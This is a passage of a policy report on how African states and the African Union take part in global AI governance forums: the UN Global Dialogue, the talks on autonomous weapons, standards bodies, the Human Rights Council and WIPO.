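Lesotho described the African Group's statement as "delivered", but it may not have been read out. Lesotho used the same word for the G77 statement, which Uruguay gave only after Lesotho had spoken. The African Group may have spoken in a thematic session, sent its text to the secretariat, or still been on the speakers' list when the second plenary ran out of time. Without the text, it is impossible to tell whether the Group asked for anything on frontier AI or how far it drew on AU policy.

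Groups had good reason to speak, since they got five minutes while single countries got three. The EU, the G77 and the Group of Friends all used their slots. A short joint African statement at the start would have let later speakers skip the familiar figures about data centres and spend their time on details.

Libya's statement added to the confusion. Mohamed al-Menfi, who heads its Presidential Council, said he was conveying an African country's views "through a unified African position". According to the United Nations transcript, he then credited five principles to NEPAD, the AU's development programme, but named only some of them, including a say in the rules, an end to the digital divide and a fair return on African data. The ones he named do not match the five pillars of AUDA-NEPAD's 2025 roadmap. He may have been referring to another document, or the interpreter may have lost track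 of what he was saying.

The AU's main AI policy, the Continental AI Strategy, was also barely mentioned. No African speaker in the plenaries clearly named it, although a garbled passage from Chad about "a document of reference for the continent" may refer to it. Rwanda instead cited the declaration from the 2025 summit in Kigali, which it said 49 African countries had adopted together with the AU and Smart Africa. In the safety session, South Africa credited the OECD's principles, the Hiroshima process and the EU's AI Act with setting a shared baseline. According to the United Nations, Australia mentioned the AU's strategy in that session as an example of adapting shared principles to a region.

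### Who could not come

Linda Bonyo told the closing session that visa refusals had kept some Africans outside government from attending, among them Frida Mwangi, who works in the AI industry. Bonyo estimated that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to get to Geneva, while some others had spent €200. She also said that Africa accounted for seven in ten visa refusals, but did not say which countries' visas she had counted.

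The problem affected what delegates heard. Bonyo said that no AI workers took part in her session on human rights, although it covered working conditions. AI workers include the people who label data and screen violent material for technology companies, many of them in Kenya. A minister could describe their work but not answer questions about it from experience. Bonyo personally favoured an "AI passport" that would make travel to such meetings easier. Earlier invitations and more online speaking slots would be quicker to arrange.

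### What the co-chairs took up

The co-chairs promised a written summary of the agreements and differences. In their closing speeches, recorded in the United Nations transcript, they made a first selection from the requests raised over the two days.

Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, repeated several points that African ministers had made. He said the AI divide was about the capacity to shape and govern the technology as well as access to it, and that capacity-building must mean "co-creation, not consumption". He mentioned the thousands of languages that AI serves badly. He also included Kenya's and Costa Rica's idea, as a "shared minimum baseline" to help shape safety frameworks, with common technical standards.

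Neither co-chair's closing speech mentioned the Global Fund, affordable computing power or control over national data, or took up the calls by Eswatini and Mali for binding or clear international rules. Only a remark about independent courts keeping AI accountable to people faintly echoed Eswatini's worry about AI growing outside human authority. Closing speeches are short, and the two ambassadors had many colleagues to thank, but the omissions fit a pattern African diplomats will recognise from other negotiations, in which everyone accepts capacity-building in principle before anyone has agreed to pay for it.

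African governments can still pursue the fund in the General Assembly, where they have 54 votes and where Guterres planned to send his recommendations. Doing so would be a better test of support for the fund than applause in Geneva.

### The next meetings

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, possibly on 3 and 4 May, alongside a UN forum on science, technology and innovation. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies will take over coordination from the ITU and UNESCO. The Scientific Panel will have another report ready. African missions in New York will handle the meeting, and they can use what their colleagues in Geneva learned in July only if someone passes it on to them.

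Switzerland's AI summit opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027. It is part of the summit series that began at Bletchley Park, which runs outside the UN, and the host can set its agenda more freely. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, has another platform as co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, which shares the "AI for Good" name with the ITU's annual summit in Geneva. A co-chair can promote a subject more easily than a minister who has three minutes to speak, but Kagame would have to choose between Rwanda's priorities and the continent's.

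Namibia's minister, Emma Theofelus, said more clearly than any other African speaker what she wanted by May. On the closing panel she asked for a flexible framework that small states could use as a template for their own laws, for more trained regulators, and for regular exchanges of evidence between governments, companies and researchers. Ten months is very little time to train regulators. A template is more realistic and would fit well with the model law that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has proposed.

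## African states in Geneva's talks on weapons, standards and rights

African states have had very different results across Geneva's forums. At the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), they won changes to treaties by withholding their consent. In the talks on autonomous weapons, they have asked for binding rules for years, but Russia and the United States have so far prevented negotiations. There is little sign of African influence on technical standards for AI.

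### How the weapons talks work

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. It has 128 parties. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has met under the convention to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Any party can send a delegation, and many of the delegates are diplomats rather than technical specialists.

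The group works by consensus. The chair circulates a text, delegations propose changes, and the group adopts the result only if no party objects. A single party can therefore block a strong rule that all the others support. African parties have the same veto as Russia, but it is little help to a state that wants something new. Egypt and Nigeria have no veto because they signed the convention without ratifying it.

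In 2023 the parties told the group to agree on the elements of an "instrument", without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group then met for 30 days over three years. When its Dutch chair opened the last session, he described the group's task as "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations (2026).

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply, and requires control and human judgement over such weapons. It also covers ways to reduce risks and hold people responsible.

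Delegations made concessions to reach agreement. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. Brazil regretted that the text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability. Traceability means that investigators can work out afterwards how a weapon came to hit its target. It would have helped in Libya, where UN investigators could not establish whether a drone had chosen a human target by itself.

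### The African Group and South Africa

In 2018 the African Group told the expert group that states should ban weapons that are not under human control. On 3 December 2021 it asked for a new binding instrument, with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control. Namibia delivered that statement, according to the speakers' list kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation. When the AU's Peace and Security Council backed human control in April 2026, it repeated what African diplomats had said in Geneva for years, but it did not call for a treaty on these weapons.

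At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, South Africa asked for a "clear negotiating mandate" and said that, after more than ten years of discussion, the parties should build on the expert group's work and not dilute it. It also warned against moving the talks outside the convention, because competing forums could deepen divisions between states.

These two aims are hard to combine, since governments that oppose a mandate can veto it under the convention. After the convention's parties agreed only on limited rules for landmines in 1996, South Africa joined other governments in negotiating a complete ban outside it. A South African diplomat, Jacob Selebi, chaired the final talks in Oslo in 1997. The rules there allowed a vote, and the conference did not accept the exceptions that the United States wanted. Zambia later hosted an African conference that helped build support for the 2008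 ban on cluster munitions, which was also negotiated outside the convention.

The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban, and they would probably stay out of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons too. Landmines were also an old weapon that many armies could do without, while armies are only beginning to buy autonomous drones. South Africa has good reason to want the main producers to take part in the talks. But most African states import these weapons, so a treaty without the producers could still stop African armies from buying the worst of them.

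### The Freetown communiqué

In April 2024 Sierra Leone hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in Freetown for members of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. In *Keynote Address*, Bio (2024), Sierra Leone's president, called it the first African regional gathering on the subject. His presence gave the meeting more weight than a workshop for officials would have had. Much of the impetus came from Geneva. The Calabash Newspaper reported that Lansana Gberie, the country's ambassador there, had stressed how urgent the problem was and linked that urgency to the decision to hold the conference.

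In the ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), the governments' representatives made four commitments:

- To support the urgent negotiation of a binding instrument, with specific prohibitions and regulations.
- To strengthen regional cooperation and develop common positions.
- To work with international organisations, civil society and academics.
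- To endorse work towards a common regional position and carry it out together.

Their stated reasons were more specific to West Africa than their commitments. They feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and trade, and would reach terrorists and criminal networks. They also recalled that poorly regulated arms traffic had worsened the region's existing conflicts. A rule that binds only armies would not remove this danger, because an armed group can modify a commercial drone. A rule that also required governments to control exports and the transfer of parts could still limit the supply.

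The communiqué does not bind ECOWAS members, and its last commitment is rather weak, since a government can support "the process of working towards" a common position for years without having one. The AU did not organise the meeting, but the AU Commission's director of conflict management spoke there, according to *Remarks by Dr. Alhaji Sarjoh Bah* (2024). The delegates built on earlier African positions, citing the African Group's 2021 statement and Resolution 473 of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

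Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025. They are among the countries for which the issue is most pressing, as all three are fighting jihadist groups. They voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2025, so they have not turned against international rules, but a common ECOWAS position would no longer cover them.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke in Geneva for 42 countries that considered the expert group's draft good enough to start negotiations. Nigeria, the largest member of ECOWAS, joined them in November along with Angola, Mozambique and Hungary, bringing the total to 46, according to *Will states take the next step in 2026?* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the figure above 70 by September 2026. The Freetown conference may have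 encouraged Nigeria to join, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the expert group's report. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the wording changed:

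| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" both in brackets, meaning disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

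The parties adopted the last version. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". Løvold, whose organisation supports a treaty, thought states serious about protecting people would have to go elsewhere.

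The word "elaborate" commits the group to producing an instrument, which it did not have to do before, and even a non-binding text could influence how armies train and what they buy. But the binding treaty that the African Group requested in 2021 is legally no closer, and Russia or the United States can block it again in 2028.

African states contributed to the majority, but there is less evidence that they shaped the text. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the conference. JURIST names seven countries that led support for a treaty: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. None is African, and Løvold mentions no African delegation in his account of the final night. African diplomats may well have argued for stronger language in private, where the parties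 did most of the bargaining.

Developing countries had also missed a chance to preside over the conference. In 2025 the parties invited the Non-Aligned Movement, to which almost every African state belongs, to nominate the president. The movement nominated no one, so the post went to Switzerland. Uganda's representative explained this at the opening of the preparatory committee, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). A president cannot overrule Russia, but decides which draft delegations see next and how long they keep negotiating.

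Uganda chaired the parties' annual meeting in 2025. The post offered little opportunity for influence, because the meeting skipped its general debate and ended after 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

### Votes in New York

African states have a better chance of getting what they want in the General Assembly, because each country has one vote and none has a veto. When its disarmament committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, Egypt voted in favour and said an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

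In November 2025 the committee approved another resolution on these weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United Nations voting record lists 45 African states in favour, none against and Burundi abstaining. The other eight African states do not appear in the record. The full Assembly then adopted the text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6. A year later 163 states supported a new resolution in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

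Fewer African states voted in favour when the committee voted on single paragraphs. Only 35 voted on operative paragraph 3 of the 2025 text, which five countries opposed, and all 35 supported it. Ten others, including Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, supported the whole resolution but did not vote on that paragraph. Some may have had doubts about it, and others may have had nobody in the room, since the committee can vote on dozens of paragraphs in a day.

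African governments are less united on related subjects. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the committee approved a general resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5. A more specific resolution, on the risks of using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, had 44 abstentions in committee. Burundi and the Central African Republic were among nine states that voted against it in a later count reported by the United Nations.

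In 2025 the African Group sponsored resolutions on Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, the dumping of radioactive waste and a regional disarmament centre, and the committee adopted all three without a vote. Other countries led on AI. The Group could sponsor a resolution proposing treaty talks under the Assembly's rules, the method that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But the nuclear powers ignored that treaty, and the makers of autonomous weapons could ignore a new one.

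### Technical standards

Standards bodies decide, for example, how to test an AI system or what a company must record about it. Governments run one of the two most important procedures in Geneva, and national standards organisations run the other.

At the ITU, governments and member companies send written proposals to a study group, where engineers turn them into a draft. Most technical drafts then go through a four-week "last call", and the ITU approves them if nobody raises a substantial objection. Drafts that affect regulation take longer because the ITU must first consult governments. A government can stop such a draft by objecting at the final meeting, so a small African delegation has real power if it has read the text and attends.

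ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, which choose their own experts. If Kenya's standards bureau wanted a rule that companies testing a chatbot must report its results separately for each language, it would write a proposal and persuade at least four other members to send experts as well. These experts would draft the standard over two or three years while national bodies sent in comments. The draft would then need two-thirds of the votes of the committee's participating members, with no more than a quarter of all votes against.

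In the final ballot, Kenya would have one vote, the same as the United States. But most of the content would already be settled by then, and the people who write the early drafts often work for large technology companies that pay for their time. A national standards bureau that joins only for the ballot can reject a bad standard or ask for limited corrections. To get its language rule into the text, it would need to send an engineer to working-group meetings for years.

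Only a few African bodies, including Kenya's, are full members of SC 42, and good figures on individual African experts are scarce. Membership is a poor measure of activity, since a body can vote regularly without ever sending an engineer. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked that developing countries take part "substantively" in setting AI standards and methods for evaluating systems. This request suggests that their current role is fairly small, but it does not measure their participation.

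There is no clear example of African delegates changing an AI standard at either body. Cocoa is a more encouraging case. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, which grow more than half of the world's supply, were closely involved in an ISO standard for sustainable cocoa published in 2019. They were not satisfied with it as a basis for their own farms and went on to develop an African standard. They could do this because chocolate makers need their beans. African countries have no comparable leverage over AI companies, though their languages may give them some. A company that wants to sell a reliable Hausa assistant needs people who can test it.

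Some ITU study groups already have regional groups for Africa, where officials can prepare joint proposals. Language testing would be a sensible subject for such a proposal. It is narrow, African experts know more about it than most other participants, and they could use evidence from the joint tests in which Kenya took part. A language testing standard could also cover dangerous requests, which would make it useful for frontier models.

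### The Human Rights Council

African states hold 13 of the 47 seats on the Human Rights Council, tied with Asia for the largest share of any region. The Council cannot write binding law by itself, but it can order studies, appoint investigators and start treaty talks.

Morocco belongs to the small group of countries, led by South Korea, that has drafted the Human Rights Council's resolutions on new digital technologies since 2019. The 2023 resolution explicitly addressed AI and urged attention to human rights throughout a system's life, including through impact assessments. The Council adopted it without a vote, so there is no record of which African members actively supported it. Helping to draft the resolution gave Morocco more influence than a vote would have, but the final text doesn't show which passages it wrote.

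African votes have been decisive on other issues in the Council. In 2014 South Africa and Ecuador proposed talks on a treaty to regulate transnational corporations. The Council agreed by 20 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions, and ten of the 20 votes came from Africa. The talks have not yet produced a treaty, mainly because the countries where many large companies are based dislike the idea. Campaigners now want the treaty to cover AI supply chains.

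The African Group has also created an institution there. After a police officer killed George Floyd in the United States in 2020, Burkina Faso asked for an urgent debate on the Group's behalf. The Group first wanted an international inquiry into the United States but had to settle for a report. A year later it won agreement on a panel of experts to examine racism in policing around the world. It could do the same for AI, for example by asking for an expert to investigate how companies treat the Africans who label their data. The expert could visit countries, question companies and publish the answers, but could not fine anyone.

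### Traditional knowledge at WIPO

The African Group has its clearest record of changing international law at WIPO, whose members have negotiated since 2001 over genetic resources, such as medicinal plants, and traditional knowledge about them. The Group wanted patent applicants to say where both came from. The San people of southern Africa, for instance, had long chewed the hoodia plant to suppress hunger before a South African research council patented its active compounds in the 1990s, and they only later obtained an agreement to share the profits.

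In May 2024 WIPO's members adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose the source of any genetic resources or related knowledge on which an invention is based. African states did not get everything they wanted, because a country that joins generally cannot cancel a patent just because the applicant failed to disclose the source, unless there was fraud. The treaty takes effect only after 15 ratifications, and Malawi's was the first.

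The Group's influence is even clearer in another treaty, adopted in Riyadh that November, which simplifies the registration of designs such as a fabric pattern or the shape of a chair. Richer countries had wanted it for years. The African Group refused to let the final negotiations begin unless the treaty allowed countries to ask applicants about traditional knowledge and cultural expressions. The United States and others resisted, and the dispute held up the treaty for most of a decade. The adopted text lets countries ask for this information when it is relevant to whether a design qualifies.

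WIPO and the weapons convention both normally work by consensus, but in Riyadh the African Group could withhold something that others wanted. Russia and the United States are content for the talks on autonomous weapons to go slowly, so African states gain nothing by delaying them. Withholding agreement could also work for AI if a company or a powerful government needed African states' consent, perhaps for access to data.

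WIPO's members are still discussing protection for other traditional knowledge and for cultural expressions, such as songs and stories. These talks could eventually affect AI developers that train models on recordings of folk tales. Governments also exchange views in WIPO's regular "conversation" on AI and intellectual property, which began in 2019, but they do not negotiate rules there.

African negotiators would face a hard choice if these talks turned to training data. The Group has also long argued for wider copyright exceptions for education and research. An exception that let a university in Dakar train a Wolof model on published books might let a foreign company do the same, while strict protection for Wolof stories could stop both from using them. One solution would be to give non-commercial researchers free access and require companies to negotiate with the community, though someone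 would still have to decide what counts as commercial.

### The cost of taking part

The diplomats who follow these talks have a crowded calendar. In 2026 the Arms Trade Treaty conference met in Geneva from 24 to 28 August, with South Africa presiding, and Sierra Leone delivered the African Group's statement (2026). The experts on autonomous weapons met from 31 August to 4 September, and the preparatory committee for the November conference met the following week. A diplomat covering disarmament therefore had three consecutive weeks of meetings, while also having to read texts and obtain instructions from the capital.

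An African mission in Geneva may have fewer than ten diplomats, compared with dozens at large missions, and they also cover human rights, health, trade, refugees and labour. The weapons conference in November was due to end on a Friday but ran into the early hours of Saturday, and the key wording changed between 2:00 and 3:30 a.m. A two-person delegation has to stay up or leave the decision to others. The ITU had also scheduled its main conference, in Doha, for the same month, so a government with only one AI specialist had to choose between the two meetings.

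Linda Bonyo of the Lawyers Hub estimated that African participants in the Global Dialogue would each need €2,500 a trip. At that rate, sending an adviser from home three times for the 2026 weapons meetings would have cost about €7,500. A middle-sized country's defence ministry could afford this, but a university or a small standards bureau often could not, and standards work can require several trips a year.

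The weapons convention's sponsorship programme helps delegates from poorer countries, and the Human Rights Council's trust fund helps the least developed countries and small island states. Both depend on voluntary contributions. The meetings themselves can also run short of money. In 2017 the expert group on autonomous weapons cancelled its first planned session because some parties had not paid their dues.

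Visas are a bigger problem for technical experts than for diplomats. Switzerland has promised to let official delegates reach UN meetings, but an engineer going to an ISO working group usually has to apply for a visa like any other traveller. Standards bodies often meet online, which avoids this problem, but people who attend in person still have an advantage in informal bargaining.

Bonyo thinks too much of the discussion about AI takes place in Geneva, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Moving some meetings to Nairobi, which has a large UN office, would make it easier for Africans outside government to attend. But a small mission benefits from having so many organisations in one city, because the same diplomat can go to the ITU in the morning and WIPO in the afternoon. Spreading the talks over several continents could cost that mission more than it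 saves.

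## Whether the African Union can speak with one voice and be heard

African states had their clearest success at WIPO in Geneva, where they stayed united and richer countries needed their consent. Some observers think the AU can bring similar unity to AI and shape how governments see the subject before they settle the wording of any agreement. Others think the AU mostly produces documents that its members and foreign companies can ignore. Earlier African negotiations partly support both views. The AU has agreed on principles and presented them internationally, but it has found it much harder to get its members to accept obligations or other countries to pay.

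### The case for early influence

In her book *Digital Empires*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford describes three centres of digital power. Private companies lead the American model, the state directs industry in the Chinese one, and the European Union relies mostly on regulation. Each can extend its choices abroad. Foreign firms follow EU law to sell in Europe, and ministries come to depend on American cloud services or Chinese networks.

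Spiniello agrees that rules spread through such ties but finds this account incomplete because it treats every other country mainly as a recipient of rules. African governments have their own priorities, and through the AU they can state them and coordinate before a negotiation reaches its final stages. Spiniello cites the Continental AI Strategy as an example but does not argue that the AU is becoming a fourth empire.

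Concepts can matter a great deal in a negotiation, and the African Union's 55 member states can introduce them without having a cloud industry. For example, once diplomats accept that a community has a claim to its recorded language, a company can no longer satisfy them just by removing names from the data.

African states can speak with one voice without all agreeing. Windhoek Express's *AI rules are being written now* describes a collective voice as "coordinated influence" and distinguishes it from unanimity. By that standard, it would be a success if thirty African delegations arrived in New York with the same three requests.

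There is less evidence that the AU already has this kind of influence over AI. Many speakers at the Global Dialogue talked about the AI divide, but the G77 and UN officials use the term too, and no African speaker in the government plenaries clearly named the AU's Strategy.

### The case that documents are not enough

In *Africa’s AI Momentum Is Real. The Governance Beneath It Is Not*, Archer, who advises companies on governance, took South Africa's failed AI policy as a warning. The cabinet approved the draft on 25 March 2026, and the minister withdrew it on 27 April because it cited articles that did not exist. The draft had passed every formal check. Archer concluded that such documents "capture intent" but do not control decisions. A more useful question is who can stop an AI system from going into use, and whether that person has ever done so.

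Nobody at the AU, including the Commission, can stop a hospital in Lusaka from buying a faulty diagnostic tool or an American company from selling it. But Archer was writing mainly about companies and ministries, and called the AU's framework "a real foundation". Archer's argument is more a reason to enforce the Strategy through national governments than to give up on it.

Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* (2026) is more critical of the AU itself, calling the gap between what the Assembly decides and what AU institutions deliver "structural" and "persistent". It compares AI with the African free trade area, which governments agreed to before they had the payment systems and common procedures to make it work. It proposes monitoring, regular reports by member states and a way to settle disputes. Member states would have to give the AU those powers,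 and they have not yet opened the court they agreed to create.

A report by the Lawyers Hub in Kenya and France's development agency, summarised by iAfrica (2026), counted 39 African countries with working data protection authorities, up from fewer than ten in 2015, but found that this progress had brought little influence over global AI rules. For example, the EU wrote its AI Act without African input, and African states are largely absent from the OECD's work on AI. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because no African state belongs to the OECD and the EU does not give outside governments a vote on its laws. But they fit the observation in Tech Policy Press' *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* that regulatory influence tends to follow market size and control of infrastructure.

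ECDPM, a European think tank that works on relations with Africa, takes a position between the two sides. In its November 2026 paper, Okolo and colleagues found that African governments have made uneven progress and paid too little attention to how much AI rules depend on data rules. They want work on data infrastructure, institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability to proceed at the same time. The advice is sound, but few African ministries have the staff to do all of it at once.

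### The common position on cyberspace

The AU's 2024 position on how international law applies in cyberspace is the best precedent for Spiniello's view. Mohamed Helal, the special rapporteur who drafted it, described the process in *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* on EJIL: Talk!.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March to July 2023 | More than 200 people attend training online, in Addis Ababa and in New York, with Canadian funding |
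| May 2023 | Helal submits a first draft to the AU Commission on International Law |
| June 2023 | Member states receive a second draft |
| August 2023 | The Peace and Security Council sets up an expert group open to every AU member |
| November and December 2023 | The group meets in Tunisia, with German and British money, and settles almost all of the text |
| 9 January 2024 | The group agrees on the remaining paragraphs |
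| 29 January 2024 | The Council adopts the position unanimously |

The training came first because many governments had few lawyers who knew the subject. The trainers included editors of the Tallinn Manual, an influential Western-led study of law in cyberspace. The AU invited African law professors to challenge what the trainers taught. During the drafting, Moroccan security experts explained types of intrusion to the diplomats, and specialists from Cameroon and Tanzania explained how investigators trace an attack.

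Under the resulting position, a state acts unlawfully whenever it accesses computer systems on another state's territory without authorisation. The AU adopted this view even though Britain, which helped pay for the Tunisia meeting, has long denied that international law contains a separate rule of this kind.

The number of states behind a position also matters more in this field than in most, because customary international law develops from what states do and what they believe the law requires. A statement by 55 states is therefore evidence of the law itself. The AU sent the text to the UN working group on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG*, and in March 2024 the UN's chief lawyer opened an event to mark its adoption. The EU published its own common declaration that November, ten months after the AU. It is harder to show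 that the African text changed any other government's views.

Helal credited the open process but admitted that members' interests had been aligned from the start. African states are neither the main targets nor leading perpetrators of hostile cyber operations. The cyber position also required no government to spend money or change a law. Agreeing on AI is harder in both respects, since some members buy surveillance tools that others might want to restrict. The AU could still use the same method for its delayed position on AI by choosing a narrower question, naming one drafter and inviting every member to the same discussions.

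### Thirty years of climate talks

African governments have negotiated on climate both separately and as a group since the first UN climate conference in 1995. Carnegie Endowment's *Who Speaks for Africa at COP?* (2024) explains that small states can draw on the technical and political resources of Nigeria, Egypt and South Africa, and that African delegations have grown faster than any other region's. The group's negotiators report to Africa's environment ministers and ultimately to a committee of heads of state, according to MyJoyOnline's *Climate change*. Leadership on AI is less clear, because the communications ministers, the Peace and Security Council and Abiy Ahmed as champion all have a claim to it.

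The climate negotiators also handle differences by making one submission for the group and letting individual countries add their own to explain national circumstances, a member told Dialogue Earth. A similar arrangement for AI would let Kenya ask for stricter safety tests without holding up a common request for computing power.

This system has put African ideas into a treaty. In 2013 African negotiators proposed a global goal on adapting to climate change, and two years later governments included one in the Paris Agreement. Adaptation had received much less attention than cutting emissions, so the goal changed what governments have to discuss and measure.

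African negotiators also pushed for the fund that compensates poorer countries for climate damage, but by the 2025 climate conference it had just over $800 million against needs in the billions, according to Africa Adaptation Initiative's *Africa COP30 AGN highlights importance of loss damage funding*. Akinyugha and Newsom (2025), in *10 years after Paris*, concluded that the climate conferences have failed to deliver meaningful finance or action for Africa. The Global Fund for AI that African ministers want could easily end up short of money too.

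The Carnegie Endowment thinks it is unclear whether the group's greater visibility will lead to better results, and it points to conflicts among members, since an island such as Mauritius has very different priorities from Chad. Events in late 2009 showed that unity can win concessions but can also break down quickly. At talks in Barcelona, African delegates refused to continue with parts of the agenda until rich countries gave more time to discussing their own emission targets, and the delegates got that time. A month later in Copenhagen, Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, representing Africa's leaders, joined France in backing a finance proposal that fell far below what African negotiators had wanted. The AU would do well to agree with its AI champion in advance on what he may concede.

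### The Malabo Convention

The sceptics' main evidence is the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and data protection. According to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa’s Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*, Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia had not ratified the convention when it took effect in 2023, nine years after the AU adopted it.

Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* put the number of Malabo Convention ratifications at 16 in October 2025. Youth Democracy Cohort's *The Malabo Convention* puts it at 20 of 55 AU members in 2026. That figure is the newest available, but it comes from a group that campaigns for ratification. If it is right, ratification has sped up, but almost two-thirds of AU members have still not ratified the treaty.

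Chatham House blames the treaty's design for much of the delay. The treaty combines electronic transactions, personal data and cybersecurity, which African countries usually regulate in separate laws. A government that accepts the data rules but disagrees with the definition of a cybercrime has a reason not to ratify any of it. Countries also differ on what counts as evidence and on when police may intercept messages. The treaty has no mechanism for monitoring compliance, and parts of it are outdated.

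Governments were willing to regulate. The Lawyers Hub counts about 45 African countries with data protection laws, so more than half of them have such laws but have not ratified the AU treaty. This is a poor sign for a binding African convention on AI, at least a broad one. The model law that the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights has proposed would suit these governments better.

African states influenced the UN convention against cybercrime largely without the AU, which makes the AU's weakness more obvious. An Algerian diplomat chaired the committee that drafted it, African countries pressed for help with training and equipment, and 21 of them signed within a week of its opening in Hanoi in October 2025. Signing is much easier than ratifying, so the signatures are weak evidence of what they will do next. Algeria and Nigeria, which led the African effort, had not ratified the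 AU's Malabo Convention, and the African Group in the talks did not represent an AU position. Some African delegations cited Malabo's shortcomings as a reason to support the UN treaty.

### Deals with outside partners

The AU Commission has its own agreement with Google, but most AI partnerships are between a foreign power or company and a single African state. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes how many of these there now are. China's Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories. Chinese firms are funding ten times as much new African power capacity as American firms, in 15 countries compared with three. Western governments and donors have tended to pay for research, training and help with drafting rules, while American companies build infrastructure. Microsoft, for example, committed another $329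 million to South Africa in April 2026.

The Gulf states are newer partners. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion plan for AI in Africa in November 2025, and around the end of that year Ghana signed a $1 billion deal with the Emirates for a technology hub. Okolo warns that such money can strengthen authoritarian governments, and notes that the Emirates have supported armed groups in countries including Sudan. The Emirates deny arming either side there.

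These deals make it harder for governments to agree on rules. Suppose the AU wanted every foreign cloud supplier to let ministries move their data to a competitor. A government that had just signed a long contract might ask for an exemption to protect the investment. Its neighbour, hoping to get a data centre too, might then promise the same supplier softer terms. The policy could fail this way even if neither government opposed it in public.

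Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) therefore recommends that deals on data, minerals, labour and infrastructure follow national law and regional frameworks based on the AU's Strategy, so that dominant AI powers cannot settle the terms with one country at a time. Finance ministers may not find this attractive, because the AU has no data centre to offer a country that turns down a foreign one, and because having several foreign partners is safer than relying on one, as Okolo also argues.

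Minerals could give African governments more bargaining power. Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and the AU has a Green Minerals Strategy that favours processing such minerals in Africa, although members have not ratified it. But mining rights belong to states, and in December 2025 Congo signed a minerals partnership with the United States on its own. African governments could jointly demand computing power in exchange for minerals only if the few countries with the minerals agreed, and those countries could usually get a better price alone.

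### Too many forums

The AU also competes for its members' attention with other organisations, including Smart Africa, the alliance behind the Africa AI Council. The East African Community has adopted its own AI fund and coordination framework. In 2026 the organisation of French-speaking countries held its first forum on digital governance, in Geneva. In *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum*, Whitehead (2026) counted the organisation's work as a fourth AI rulebook for Francophone Africa.

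More AI bodies may follow. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports on a new Africa Public Interest AI Council that will advise governments. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* reports that Lassina Zerbo, a former prime minister of Burkina Faso, used a forum in Lomé to call for a continental AI agency.

Some of this variety is useful. A smaller group can move faster than 55 governments, and French-speaking officials may contribute more in a meeting held in French. But the variety strains ministries with one or two AI specialists, who have to read every draft and may promise slightly different things in each forum. A foreign government can also choose the African forum most likely to agree with it. The AU's infrastructure commissioner already sits on Smart Africa's board and could ask both organisations to negotiate from the same text.

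### Cooperation with Europe

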